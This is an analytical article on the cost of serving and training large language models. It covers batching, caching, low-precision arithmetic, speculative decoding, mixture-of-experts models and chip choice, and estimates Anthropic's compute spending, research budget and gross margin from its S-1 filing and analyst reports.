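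Batching also explains why fast replies cost more, since an operator that promises faster replies has to keep its batches smaller. Erdil calculates the trade-off between the speed each customer gets and the cost per token, and compares it with market prices from 2024. The fastest provider using GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia makes) sold the small model Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens a second for $0.20 per million tokens. At that price, a chip rented at $2 an hour has to produce 10 million tokens an hour, or about 2,800 a second, to cover its rent. The provider must have been serving at least seven such customers per chip at once, unless it was losing money or paying much less for its chips.

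### Prompt caching

While a model reads a prompt, it calculates intermediate values for every token and keeps them in memory so it can refer back to the text as it writes. With prompt caching, the operator stores those values after the reply ends. If the next request starts with the same text, the chip skips most of the computation for that text and can process more tokens in an hour.

Caching helps agents most because they reread so much. Of the 580,000 tokens that the agent in the earlier example reads over 20 steps, only 48,000 are new. With caching, the chip can skip the initial calculation for the other 92%, but the stored values take up memory, and the chip still has to read them when it generates output.

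Caching doesn't necessarily lower compute cost per dollar of revenue, because Anthropic passes much of the saving on to customers. It charges 90% less for a cached token than for a new one, so serving cost per dollar of revenue is lower on cached tokens only if they cost less than a tenth as much to serve.

### Lower-precision arithmetic

If the invented model stored each parameter in one byte instead of two, the chip would fetch half as much data and could make 80 passes a second instead of 40. With 25 customers, it would produce twice as many tokens per hour, so a million tokens would cost $0.42.

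Real gains are smaller. In Patil's tests, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers raised peak output by 31% for Llama 3.1 8B, which uses all its parameters for every token, and by 69% to 74% for the two models that use only some of theirs. By the formula, those gains lower the cost per token by 24% and by 41% to 43%, respectively. The result also depends on the chip. On Nvidia's older A100, which has no circuits for this 8-bit format, Llama did worse with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. Rounding also discards information, so an operator has to check that the model's answers haven't worsened.

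### Drafting with a small model

A large model normally needs one pass through its parameters for each token in a reply. But it can check several proposed tokens in a single pass, just as it processes several prompt tokens at once. In speculative decoding, a small, cheap model drafts the next few tokens. The large model then checks them together, keeps the ones that match what it would have generated, and replaces the first one that doesn't.

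Suppose the small model drafts four tokens, and the large model keeps two on average and adds one of its own. Each round then produces three tokens instead of one. If drafting and checking make each round take 50% longer, the chip still produces twice as many tokens per second, which halves the cost per token. With the right rule for accepting drafts, the replies are statistically the same as the large model's own.

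Speculative decoding works best on predictable text, such as standard code, where the small draft model often guesses correctly. It works less well on a chip that already handles large batches. Batching and speculative decoding both use arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle, and once batching has used it up, checking drafts that end up rejected displaces paid work. An operator therefore can't estimate the total saving by multiplying the savings from each technique.

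### Models that use only some of their parameters

A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into groups, called experts, and selects a few for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models Patil tested, uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Mixtral uses 12.9 billion of 46.7 billion. With fewer parameters to process per token, a chip can produce more tokens per hour. Patil's results suggest that the number of active parameters predicts the cost at full load better than the total number does, though three models are a small sample.

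A mixture-of-experts model still needs enough memory for all its parameters. Different customers' tokens in a batch may use different experts, so the chips may have to read most of the model from memory. The design works well with many requests spread over many linked chips, which favours large companies.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared the cost of running open models on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. Mixture-of-experts models were often the cheapest way to get a good score. Models that use all their parameters were cheaper only at the lowest scores, and they stopped improving at an error rate of around 40%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design, because the mixture-of-experts models were often newer and may have had other improvements.

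### Separating reading from writing

Reading a prompt keeps a chip's arithmetic circuits busy, while writing a reply mostly uses its memory. When one chip does both, a long prompt from one customer can delay other customers' replies. Operators who promise fast replies have to leave some capacity unused to limit these delays.

They can instead give the two jobs to separate groups of chips and pass the stored values from one group to the other. Suppose the $3 chip could safely produce only 700 tokens a second when doing both jobs, and separating them raised the average to 900 per chip across the system. The cost would fall from $1.19 to $0.93 per million tokens. The operator can also choose a different chip for each job, which can lower the hourly price. A simpler alternative is to break long prompts into pieces and process them between the tokens of other replies.

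### TPUs, Trainium and GPUs

Nvidia's GPUs began as graphics processors and can run many kinds of calculation. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are more specialised. Both have grids of multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours, which suits the matrix multiplication in language models. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* reports that Anthropic runs Claude on over a million Trainium chips and has arranged to use up to a million TPUs.

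The fastest chip isn't always the cheapest to use. If a chip that costs $2 an hour writes 800 tokens a second and one that costs $3 an hour writes 1,000, the slower chip's tokens cost $0.69 per million and the faster chip's cost $0.83. Arithmetic speed can also be a misleading measure for serving, so *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) also compares chips on their memory and the links between chips. Amazon's Trainium2 can do about 226 calculations for every byte it fetches from memory, while the H100 and several other chips are designed for 300 to 560, according to SemiAnalysis. Trainium2 therefore has more memory speed relative to its arithmetic speed, so less of its arithmetic capacity should go unused when it writes replies. Whether its tokens cost less also depends on its hourly price.

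The amount of memory on closely linked chips limits the size of model they can serve efficiently. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters needs a terabyte before it has read a single prompt. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025), a forum post, gives these capacities:

| Linked chips | Memory |
|---|---|
| Server with 8 Nvidia chips | 0.64 to 1.44 terabytes |
| Trainium2 Ultra rack | 6 terabytes |
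| Rack with 72 Nvidia GB200 or GB300 chips | 14 to 20 terabytes |
| Pod with 256 Google Ironwood TPUs | 49 terabytes |

Google's pod has the most memory because it links the most chips. Each Ironwood chip has about 191 gigabytes, slightly less than the roughly 194 gigabytes per chip in the smaller Nvidia configuration. Both per-chip figures are calculated from the totals.

Because Claude runs on all three types of chip, Anthropic can send each job to the chip that does it most cheaply, use machines that would otherwise sit idle, and buy from whichever supplier has capacity, which matters when chips are scarce. But engineers have to write and tune the software separately for each type. A small company would probably lose more on engineering than it saved on chips, but Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, so even a 1% saving would have been worth over $50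 million.

### What newer chips deliver

HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that Nvidia's newest generation, Vera Rubin, was 95% faster than the GB300 in the September 2026 results of MLPerf Inference, an industry benchmark for serving models. Its tokens are about 23% cheaper if a Vera Rubin chip costs 50% more per hour, and no cheaper if it costs 95% more. Nvidia also improved performance by up to 1.6 times through software since the previous version of the test. At the same hourly price, a gain of that size lowers the cost per token by 38% without new chips.

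Chips are improving faster at serving than at arithmetic. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, based on chip sales, that the world's capacity for serving agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Serving capacity per unit of arithmetic therefore rose by about 77%. The mix of chips can also change quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of findings, Broadcom, which makes TPUs for Google, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and their combined computing power doubled, so the average chip it shipped was about 21% more powerful.

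Output per watt matters because a data centre's power supply limits how many chips it can run. In *Anthropic: Leadership and Scale*, a note for the firm 22V Research, Peterson (2026) estimates annual revenue of $45 billion from 2 gigawatts of capacity, assuming that machines are in use 60% of the time, half the capacity is for sale and the average price is $1.75 per million tokens. With 7 gigawatts and a price of $1, he estimates more than $200 billion. The extra capacity and lower price alone would only double revenue, to $90 billion, so each watt would also have to produce at least 2.2 times as many tokens. None of these inputs come from Anthropic, and a 2.2-fold increase is more than the gain from the GB300 to Vera Rubin, even if the newer chip used no more power.

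### What is known about Anthropic's own methods

Anthropic has documented two of these ways to save money. Its price list includes prompt caching, with separate charges for storing text and reusing it. Forlini reports that the company's S-1 also describes a "proprietary orchestration layer" that assigns work to Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs. The company says the layer took "years of significant investment to build". It helps keep costs down and makes Anthropic less dependent on any one supplier, but the company doesn't quantify the savings.

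In April 2026 Anthropic said that significant Trainium2 capacity would come online in the second quarter and Trainium3 capacity later in the year. In the same announcement, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said Amazon's chips offered high performance at "significantly lower cost". The timing and the lower cost fit with the fall in Anthropic's compute ratio in the second quarter, but Jassy was selling the chips, and his statement doesn't compare the cost of a Claude token before and after the new capacity came online.

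Anthropic almost certainly batches requests. Serving one customer at a time on the hypothetical chip would cost $20.83 per million output tokens, which is most of the $25 Anthropic charged for Opus 4.8 and about four times the $5 it charged for Haiku 4.5. Lower precision, drafting, mixture-of-experts models and separating reading from writing are all standard practice or widely studied. Given the size of its compute bill, Anthropic very likely uses at least one of them, but outsiders can only infer which ones and how much they save.

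Estimates of its models' sizes are guesses too. *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, another forum post, puts Opus 4.8 at 650 billion active parameters and Mythos 5 at 1.3 trillion, while most open models have about 50 billion. If those guesses are right, we can't infer much about the absolute cost of a Claude token from results on small open models, although the techniques work the same way.

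According to Rijo, the S-1 also states that Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by 40%. A task can become cheaper because each token costs less or because the model needs fewer tokens, so the cost per token can't be worked out from this figure. Customers were still using Opus 4.8 in July, so Opus 5.5 is unlikely to have affected the second quarter.

### How fast prices have fallen

Outsiders can't see what a token costs Anthropic to serve, but they can see what AI companies charge. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports the fastest fall in these prices. It tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill over the past three years. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For mathematics it fell 16- to 19-fold a year, and for games 7- to 10-fold.

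In Roodman and Bye's main example, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 a question. Luna is a different model, so the comparison doesn't show that o3-mini became cheaper to run. The price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year when that level first becomes available, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. Losing that premium reduces the seller's margin without changing the cost of serving.

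Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They combined benchmark scores with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025, and found that the price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year among the best-value models. To remove the effect of shrinking margins, they looked at open models, which face more competition because any provider can run them. They then adjusted for hardware getting cheaper, which they estimated at 30% a year. This left a roughly threefold improvement per year from better algorithms.

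For GPQA Diamond, the 5.3-fold yearly fall in price splits into factors of about 3.2 from algorithms, 1.4 from hardware and 1.15 from competition. The last two are derived from the paper's results. On the mathematics benchmark the competition factor was about 2.5, so margins may have shrunk much more there. The algorithms factor combines the serving techniques with better training and smaller models that match older, larger ones, so the effect of batching or drafting can't be separated out.

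Estimates based on the whole market are lower. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, matched 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token for a given capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 59%. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses an index that gives more weight to heavily used models and finds a fall of about 70% a year. The average price that buyers paid per token fell by only 17% a year. The prices of existing models didn't fall, so this decline came from buyers switching to models that offered more capability for the money.

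The studies measure different things, which explains much of the gap. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that can reach a given score, while Zhu follows the list prices of all the models on sale. Customers who need only a fixed level of ability can save a great deal if they keep switching to the cheapest model that provides it. A company that always buys the best model saves much less, and many of Anthropic's customers buy Opus.

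Zhu's monthly figures are the most relevant to Anthropic's ratio. His index fell in steps as new models arrived, but didn't fall from January to July 2026. Anthropic also held its Opus price in that period. It would therefore have kept most of any reduction in its serving costs during the second quarter, which would have lowered its compute costs per dollar of revenue. List prices can't show how large any such reduction was.

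The cost of serving a token probably fell by less than in the extreme case for the second quarter, in which serving costs fell from 32 cents per dollar of revenue to 13, or by 59%. Even Nvidia's best software gain between two versions of MLPerf would cut the cost by only 38%. Fuller machines could in principle account for the rest, as Patil's measurements show, but Anthropic was already limiting customers' use in early April, so it can't have had many idle machines left.

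### Why the bill can still grow

Cheaper tokens reduce the total bill only if usage doesn't grow faster than the cost falls. If the cost per token halves and customers use three times as many tokens, the bill rises by 50%. Lower costs can cause some of that growth, because an agent that wasn't worth using for a routine job at $5 becomes worth using at 50 cents. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending has been increasing about fourfold a year, while a given level of performance has become much cheaper.

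Newer models may also use more tokens for the same request. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. One that writes 4,500 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token reply uses ten times as many tokens as a model that gives the same reply directly. Even at half the cost per token, its answer costs five times as much to produce. Customers billed by the token pay for the extra tokens, but subscribers pay nothing more while they stay within their allowance.

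In the same data, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given score fell while the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, enables new tasks largely by teaching models to use longer outputs well. It also argues that the extra expense may not last, since the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. That decline helps a customer who is satisfied with last year's abilities more than it helps a company that has to offer the best model every few months.

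Cheaper serving has a limited effect on Anthropic's compute ratio. Downing estimates that serving customers accounted for at most about 18 of the 55 cents Anthropic spent on compute per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. If every token had cost half as much to serve, with the same sales and prices, the ratio would have been at most about 9 cents lower. Faster serving software can also make research cheaper, because reinforcement learning requires models to generate huge numbers of practice answers, but Anthropic can use that saving to run more experiments instead of spending less.

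## Did training become cheaper, or only smaller relative to revenue?

Anthropic spent more on training, but less per dollar of revenue. In the first half of 2026, it spent roughly five times as much on research compute as a year earlier, while revenue grew 14-fold. Research compute therefore fell from about $1.13 per dollar of revenue to about 40 cents. Both ratios are derived, and the calculations are below.

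### A fixed budget spread over more revenue

Training spending doesn't rise with each sale, so its share of revenue can fall while the budget stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic spends $2 billion a quarter on training. That is 42 cents per dollar of the first quarter's $4.731 billion in revenue, and 17 cents per dollar of the second quarter's $11.555 billion. This 25-cent drop doesn't require cheaper chips, shorter training runs or better algorithms.

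The budget could even rise a good deal and still take a smaller share of revenue:

| Second-quarter training budget (illustrative) | Change from $2 billion | Training per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $1.0 billion | −50% | 9 cents |
| $2.0 billion | none | 17 cents |
| $3.0 billion | +50% | 26 cents |
| $4.9 billion | +144% | 42 cents |

Only the first row involves spending less. The ratio will climb again if a company keeps its research budget while its revenue shrinks.

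Research compute costs more per dollar of revenue when a company has little revenue. Epoch AI broke down the 2025 spending of two Chinese model developers using their stock-market filings. MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute in nine months and had revenue of $53 million, so it spent $2.68 per dollar of revenue. Z.ai spent $183 million in six months and had revenue of $27 million, or $6.78 per dollar. Anthropic's research budget was many times larger than either company's, but it spent far less per dollar of revenue.

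### What Anthropic spends on research compute

The figure most often given for 2025 is $4.1 billion. *Anthropic & Claude* (Basu Ray, 2026) credits it to the technology news site The Information. Epoch AI traces it to a report The Information published around December 2025, which also gave Anthropic's "optimistic" projections for the year. Both therefore rely on the same source, which predates the audited accounts.

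The $4.1 billion fits those accounts fairly well. Epoch AI adds $2.7 billion for serving, inferred from a reported gross margin of 40%, for a total of $6.8 billion. *半年亏损超800亿美元，Anthropic的钱被谁赚走了？* (刘, 2026), an article from the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, reports that the S-1 lists $7.3 billion for compute and infrastructure in all of 2025. If the $0.5 billion difference was all research, the 2025 figure would be $4.6 billion rather than $4.1 billion.

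For 2026 the research part has to be worked out by subtraction. Kahn reports that cost of revenue, the direct cost of delivering Claude to customers, was $2.4 billion in the first half, up 135% from a year earlier. That implies about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025. Taking these amounts away from total compute leaves the following:

| Period | Research compute | Revenue | Research compute per dollar of revenue (derived) |
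|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | about $1.3 billion (derived) | $1.163 billion | $1.13 |
| Full year 2025 | $4.1 billion (The Information) | $4.585 billion | $0.89 |
| First half of 2026 | about $6.5 billion (derived) | $16.286 billion | $0.40 |

Subtracting cost of revenue from the compute bill gives an exact research figure only if cost of revenue is all compute and the remaining compute is all for research. Cost of revenue probably includes some payment fees and support staff, which would make the research figure too low. Some of the remaining compute probably serves free Claude users, which would make the figure too high. These errors are unlikely to be large enough to turn a fivefold rise into a fall.

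The Yicai article cites internal Anthropic forecasts, reported early in 2026, of more than $12 billion for training in 2026 and nearly $23 billion in 2027. Half of $12 billion is $6 billion, so research spending in the first half ran close to plan, if the forecast and the subtraction count the same things. Revenue exceeded the plan: Basu Ray lists an internal projection of $20 billion to $26 billion for all of 2026, and Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in nine months. The plan implied between 46 and 60 cents of training per dollar of revenue, and Anthropic got to 40 cents because it sold more than it expected.

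### The $9.7 billion figure

Kahn describes a larger amount, $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026, as spending on "computing and infrastructure costs" for research and development. That can't be right, because the S-1's total for compute and infrastructure is $8.945 billion. Adding the $2.4 billion cost of revenue to Kahn's figure would bring compute to about $12.1 billion, or 74 cents per dollar of revenue, compared with 55 cents using the filing's figures.

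The $9.7 billion is almost certainly Anthropic's total research and development expense, including salaries and stock-based pay. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*, an article in R&D World (the magazine that published Buntz, 2026), charts $9.74 billion as Anthropic's first-half R&D beside the research budgets of Merck, Eli Lilly and Pfizer. Drugmakers' research budgets include their scientists' pay, so the comparison makes sense only if Anthropic's figure includes pay too.

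At least $0.8 billion of the $9.74 billion must then be something other than compute, even if Anthropic had used every chip for research. With research compute at about $6.5 billion, the other costs come to about $3.2 billion, which is plausible for a company whose researchers receive much of their pay in shares.

### Most research compute doesn't go into the final run

Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* uses the MiniMax and Z.ai filings to show that most R&D compute spending goes to work other than the final training run that produces a finished model, such as experiments at various scales.

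Anthropic looks similar. Its chief science officer disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Epoch AI converts such counts into dollars like this:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

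A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 112 million chip-hours on Nvidia chips that each have a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and run at 25% of that peak. At $2 an hour, the run costs about $225 million. Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve between 15% and 35% of their peak in pre-training, when a model learns from a large body of text, which gives a range of $160 million to $375 million. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, at 5% to 20% of peak, so a run of the same size using only reinforcement learning would cost between $280 million and $1.1 billion.

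These are rough ceilings for most of the year's models, and Anthropic also trains on Google's and Amazon's chips, which differ in price and speed. Even so, $6.5 billion would pay for 17 runs at $375 million each, so much of the research bill must have gone elsewhere, unless reinforcement learning dominated the runs. Basu Ray's estimates are higher for the largest models, at $500 million for Opus 4.6 and $650 million for Opus 4.7. He scaled them to match the $4.1 billion total for 2025, so they aren't independent evidence. For comparison, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

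A model of a given ability may well have become cheaper to train, because better algorithms get more out of each operation. Research spending still grew, and cheaper research can itself be a reason to do more of it. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI tools double what researchers get done, progress rises by 46%, or by 100% if the company also doubles its research compute. Faster researchers have more ideas worth testing, so each extra chip adds more to progress.

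EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of this compute and AI-driven research about 12% in the week of 13 to 20 July. We can't infer much about the full year from one week.

### Charging training at once or over a model's life

A company can treat training in two ways in its accounts. It can expense the cost, charging it in the quarter when the computing happens, or it can capitalise it, recording the model as an asset and spreading the cost over the period in which the model earns money. Suppose a company has revenue of $10 billion every quarter and spends $3 billion a quarter on other compute. In the first quarter it also spends $2 billion training a model, which it sells for the following four quarters:

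| Invented company | Compute ratio if expensed | Compute ratio if capitalised |
|---|---|---|
| Training quarter | 50 cents | 30 cents |
| Each of the next four quarters | 30 cents | 35 cents |

The total over five quarters is the same. But when research spending keeps growing, capitalising lowers the ratio in every quarter, because each quarter's charge comes partly from older, smaller bills. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts total compute spending at $433 million in 2023, and it has grown about fourfold a year since. If research compute spending grows at that rate and the company spreads each quarter's bill evenly over four quarters, starting with the current one, each quarter's charge is 64% of that quarter's spending. That would cut Anthropic's first-half ratio from 55 cents to about 40. This is close to the largest effect possible over a one-year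 life, because it capitalises the whole bill, and a company would struggle to justify treating failed experiments as an asset.

Anthropic appears to expense its training costs as it incurs them, which US accounting rules generally require for research and development, with exceptions for some software. Its research and development expense was $9.74 billion in six months, while Tully puts its capital expenditure at $482 million. If Anthropic had capitalised most of its training, the expense would probably have been much smaller. This is an inference from the totals, as Anthropic has not been quoted on its policy, and the company may capitalise a small part.

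### When a large run falls

Because training is expensed, a run's effect on the ratio depends on when it takes place. In Basu Ray's illustration, the final run for Opus 4.6 lasts 90 days, almost exactly a quarter, and costs around $500 million. A run of that cost would have added 10.6 cents to the ratio in the first quarter of 2026, 4.3 cents in the second and 2.9 cents in the third. If it had started in the middle of the second quarter, it would have added about 2 cents in that quarter and 1.5 cents in the next.

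In practice the effect is often weaker, because Anthropic has already committed to much of its capacity and can use the chips for other work. Postponing a run then changes how compute costs are split between research and serving, but not the ratio of total compute costs to revenue. That ratio changes when a run requires Anthropic to rent extra capacity, or when the company delays a new contract until it is ready to train.

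### Is each model profitable?

Amodei has argued that accounts like these make an AI company look worse than it is. He gave a simplified example in an August 2025 interview with Stripe co-founder John Collison. A company trains a model for $100 million in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. In 2024 the company also spends $1 billion training the next model, which brings in $2 billion in 2025. In 2025 it spends $10 billion on the model after that.

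| Year | Revenue from the previous model | Cost of training the next one | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

The company's losses grow every year, yet each model that has reached the market has brought in twice what it cost to train. Amodei left out the cost of serving the models, and assumed that each would still be profitable with it included. On this view, the losses are an investment in a larger business, and they end when the next model stops costing ten times as much as the last. If the company spent another $10 billion in 2026 while the previous model brought in $20 billion, it would make a profit of $10 billion.

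Training the next model is still a cost of staying in business, because an AI company that stops training will lose customers to one that doesn't. Anthropic can't call itself profitable by leaving that cost out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as a claim that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to speed up AI development. He also links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to a period when customers found its models weaker relative to the competition. Kahn notes that many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

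A model's cost also depends on what is counted. Basu Ray puts the final run for Opus 4.5 at $400 million and whole programmes at three to five times the final run, or $1.2 billion to $2 billion in this case. If the model earned, say, $1 billion after serving costs, it made $600 million counting only the final run, but lost between $200 million and $1 billion counting the whole programme. Much of the programme's cost comes from experiments that fail or that benefit several later models, so it can't be assigned to any one model.

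Amodei is right that this year's customers aren't using the models being trained this year, so a growing company's compute ratio overstates the cost of serving them. But his argument holds only if some of the training is optional, and how much is optional depends on how long customers would keep paying for an old model. Without research compute, Anthropic would have spent about 15 cents on compute per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 instead of 55, but it could have kept that ratio only until a competitor released a better model.

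## What does the ratio say about gross margin?

Anthropic's gross margin in the first half of 2026 was about 85%, based on the cost of revenue in its S-1. In June an analyst derived a margin of 44% for the second quarter by subtracting the projected compute cost of 56 cents from each dollar of revenue. This method doesn't work because most of the compute goes to research, and gross margin excludes research costs.

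### The 44% inference

In *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI*, a PitchBook note of 9 June 2026, Rolfes read 71 cents of compute per dollar of revenue as a gross margin of about 29% in the first quarter, and 56 cents as about 44% in the second. His chart splits each dollar of revenue into compute and gross profit, with no other costs. He repeated the 44% figure in an interview with Lauricella, in *How Anthropic makes money*, and said it included everything he could piece together.

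He said that Anthropic had not published a gross margin and that the S-1 would settle the question. But his valuation depended on the estimate. He put Anthropic's fair value at $550 billion to $875 billion if its gross margin was 40% to 50%, and at $180 billion to $290 billion if it was below 35%.

Subtracting compute costs from revenue makes gross margin look too low, because it counts training and experiments as costs of delivering the product. It also leaves out direct costs other than compute, such as payment processing and customer support, which makes the margin look too high, but this error is smaller. Research compute came to about 40 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of the year, more than those other direct costs could plausibly be.

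The S-1's description of the ratio may have added to the confusion. Anthropic calls revenue per dollar of compute its "compute efficiency", and Tully says it compares sales with the data centre capacity that runs Claude, which sounds as if it counts only the cost of serving Claude. Lorica (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO* that the figures also include the cost of training new models.

The subtraction gives an implausible gross margin for 2025. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute that year and had revenue of $4.585 billion, so its gross margin would have been −59%, whereas the company expected about 40%.

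### Gross margin with the serving share as an unknown

To get from the ratio to a gross margin, we need to know what share of the compute serves paying customers:

gross margin = 1 − (serving share × compute ratio) − other direct costs per dollar of revenue

The table uses the actual second-quarter ratio of 48 cents. The last column adds 3 cents for other direct costs, which is roughly what an online shop pays to process a card payment. All the margins are derived.

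| Share of compute used for serving | Serving cost per dollar of revenue | Gross margin with no other direct costs | Gross margin with 3 cents of other direct costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 19 cents | 81% | 78% |
| 60% | 29 cents | 71% | 68% |
| 80% | 38 cents | 62% | 59% |

The same ratio is consistent with gross margins more than 20 points apart. Each 10-point increase in the serving share lowers the margin by about 5 points, while each extra cent of other direct costs per dollar of revenue lowers it by one point. The serving share is therefore the most important number to find. Rolfes implicitly set it at 100%, so his method would have given a margin of 52% at a compute cost of 48 cents per dollar of revenue.

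### Cost of revenue in the S-1

For the first half of 2026, Kahn gives a cost of revenue of $2.4 billion, which he ties to the tokens Anthropic serves. Revenue was $16.286 billion, so each dollar of it came with about 15 cents of direct cost:

1 − ($2.4 billion ÷ $16.286 billion) = 85%

This figure needs checking, because the same article treats Anthropic's entire research and development expense as research compute. Two other readings of the S-1 give the same margin. One is Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. The other is by analysts at SemiAnalysis, and is described in 许's *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

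The SemiAnalysis group also mentions an incremental gross margin, meaning the margin on added revenue, of close to 90%. Kahn's figures give 91%. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, revenue grew by $15.1 billion, while cost of revenue grew by about $1.4 billion, from $1.02 billion to $2.4 billion. The two margins would be unlikely to agree this closely if Kahn had used the wrong line of the accounts.

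All three readings, though, rest on one set of unaudited interim accounts. A rougher check compares revenue with compute costs per megawatt. According to SemiAnalysis, serving brings in more than $60 million of revenue per megawatt of computing capacity, up from about $16 million a year earlier. Tunguz, in *revenue per megawatt*, quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis as putting the cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt. If both amounts are annual, the margin on serving is between 75% and 83% at $60 million of revenue, and somewhat higher if revenue is well above that. At $16 million it is between 6% and 38%, a range that includes the 12% margin Kahn's figures imply for the first half of 2025.

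A third SemiAnalysis number is a "compute margin" of 41%, presumably the share of revenue left after all compute costs, including research. Calculated from the S-1's totals, that share is 45% in the first half and 52% in the second quarter, so the 41% must have a somewhat different basis. It could easily be mistaken for confirmation of Rolfes' estimate, but 许 warns that the various margins aren't interchangeable.

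Serving customers took at most 27% of first-half compute ($2.4 billion of the $8.945 billion that EconoTimes reports), if the $2.4 billion covers all paid use. That is below every share in the table above. There is no published cost of revenue for the second quarter alone, but the half-year total narrows it down:

| Assumption about serving | Gross margin, first quarter | Gross margin, second quarter |
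|---|---|---|
| Same cost per dollar of revenue in both quarters | 85% | 85% |
| Same total cost in both quarters | 75% | 90% |

The second-quarter gross margin was therefore between 85% and 90%, unless the serving bill shrank or serving became more expensive relative to revenue. Rolfes' figure of 44% was at least 40 points too low.

The cost line also contradicts his guess that heavy users who pay by the token might yield a gross margin of only 15% to 25%. Metered customers paid about $13.1 billion in the first half. Even if they had caused all $2.4 billion of direct costs, the margin on metered revenue would have been 82%. Some large customers with discounts may still be much less profitable than that average.

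Two costs could lower the 85% margin, though neither would bring it near 44%. Kahn doesn't make clear whether the $2.4 billion covers support and payment fees as well as tokens. Adding 3 cents per dollar of revenue for them would lower the margin to about 82%. Serving free users also takes compute, which many companies with a free version count as a marketing expense. If, say, $1 billion of the remaining compute served free users, counting it as a direct cost would lower the margin from 85% to 79%.

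Rolfes' 44% is still meaningful under another name, as an estimate of the share of revenue left after all compute costs. That is close to what a shareholder wants to know about a company that has to keep training models. He also uses it that way in his valuation, where he expects a company with a gross margin of 40% to 50% to turn 30% to 35% of revenue into free cash flow. That leaves only 10 to 15 cents per dollar of revenue for salaries, sales, taxes and equipment, with hardly any room for a large training bill. Using 85% in his model would therefore badly overvalue the company, because it would leave out the cost of training.

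### How the margin got to 85%

Anthropic's gross margin was −94% in 2024, according to The Information's *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts*. Tunguz translates this as $1.94 of compute for every dollar of revenue. On revenue of $386 million, that is about $750 million of direct costs, excluding research spending.

Anthropic had aimed for a gross margin of 50% in 2025, but in December it said it expected 40%. Longterm Wiki, summarising an earlier report by The Information, attributes most of the shortfall to serving the models, which cost more than planned as they became more demanding to run. It describes the 40% as the margin on sales to businesses and developers, so the figure may leave out consumer subscriptions. Ten percentage points of margin on the year's revenue of $4.585 billion come to about $460 million.

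| Period | Gross margin | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −94% | The Information |
| First half of 2025 | 12% | Derived from Kahn's figures |
| 2025 | 50%, later 40% | Anthropic's forecasts, reported by The Information |
| Spring 2026 | over 70% | SemiAnalysis estimate, for serving |
| First half of 2026 | 85% | Derived from the S-1's cost of revenue |
| 2028 | 77% | Projection shared with investors before the S-1 |

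The spring estimate comes from Galileo Research (2026), which quotes SemiAnalysis as saying the margin on serving rose from 38% to over 70% while annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $44 billion. Futurum gives the 2028 projection and puts the margin at roughly 50% in early June 2026. These numbers don't all measure the same thing, but the rise is much too large to be explained by differences in definition. If the 40% figure for 2025 was right and covered the whole company, the margin in the second half of that year was about 49%, which is between the margins for the half-years before and after it.

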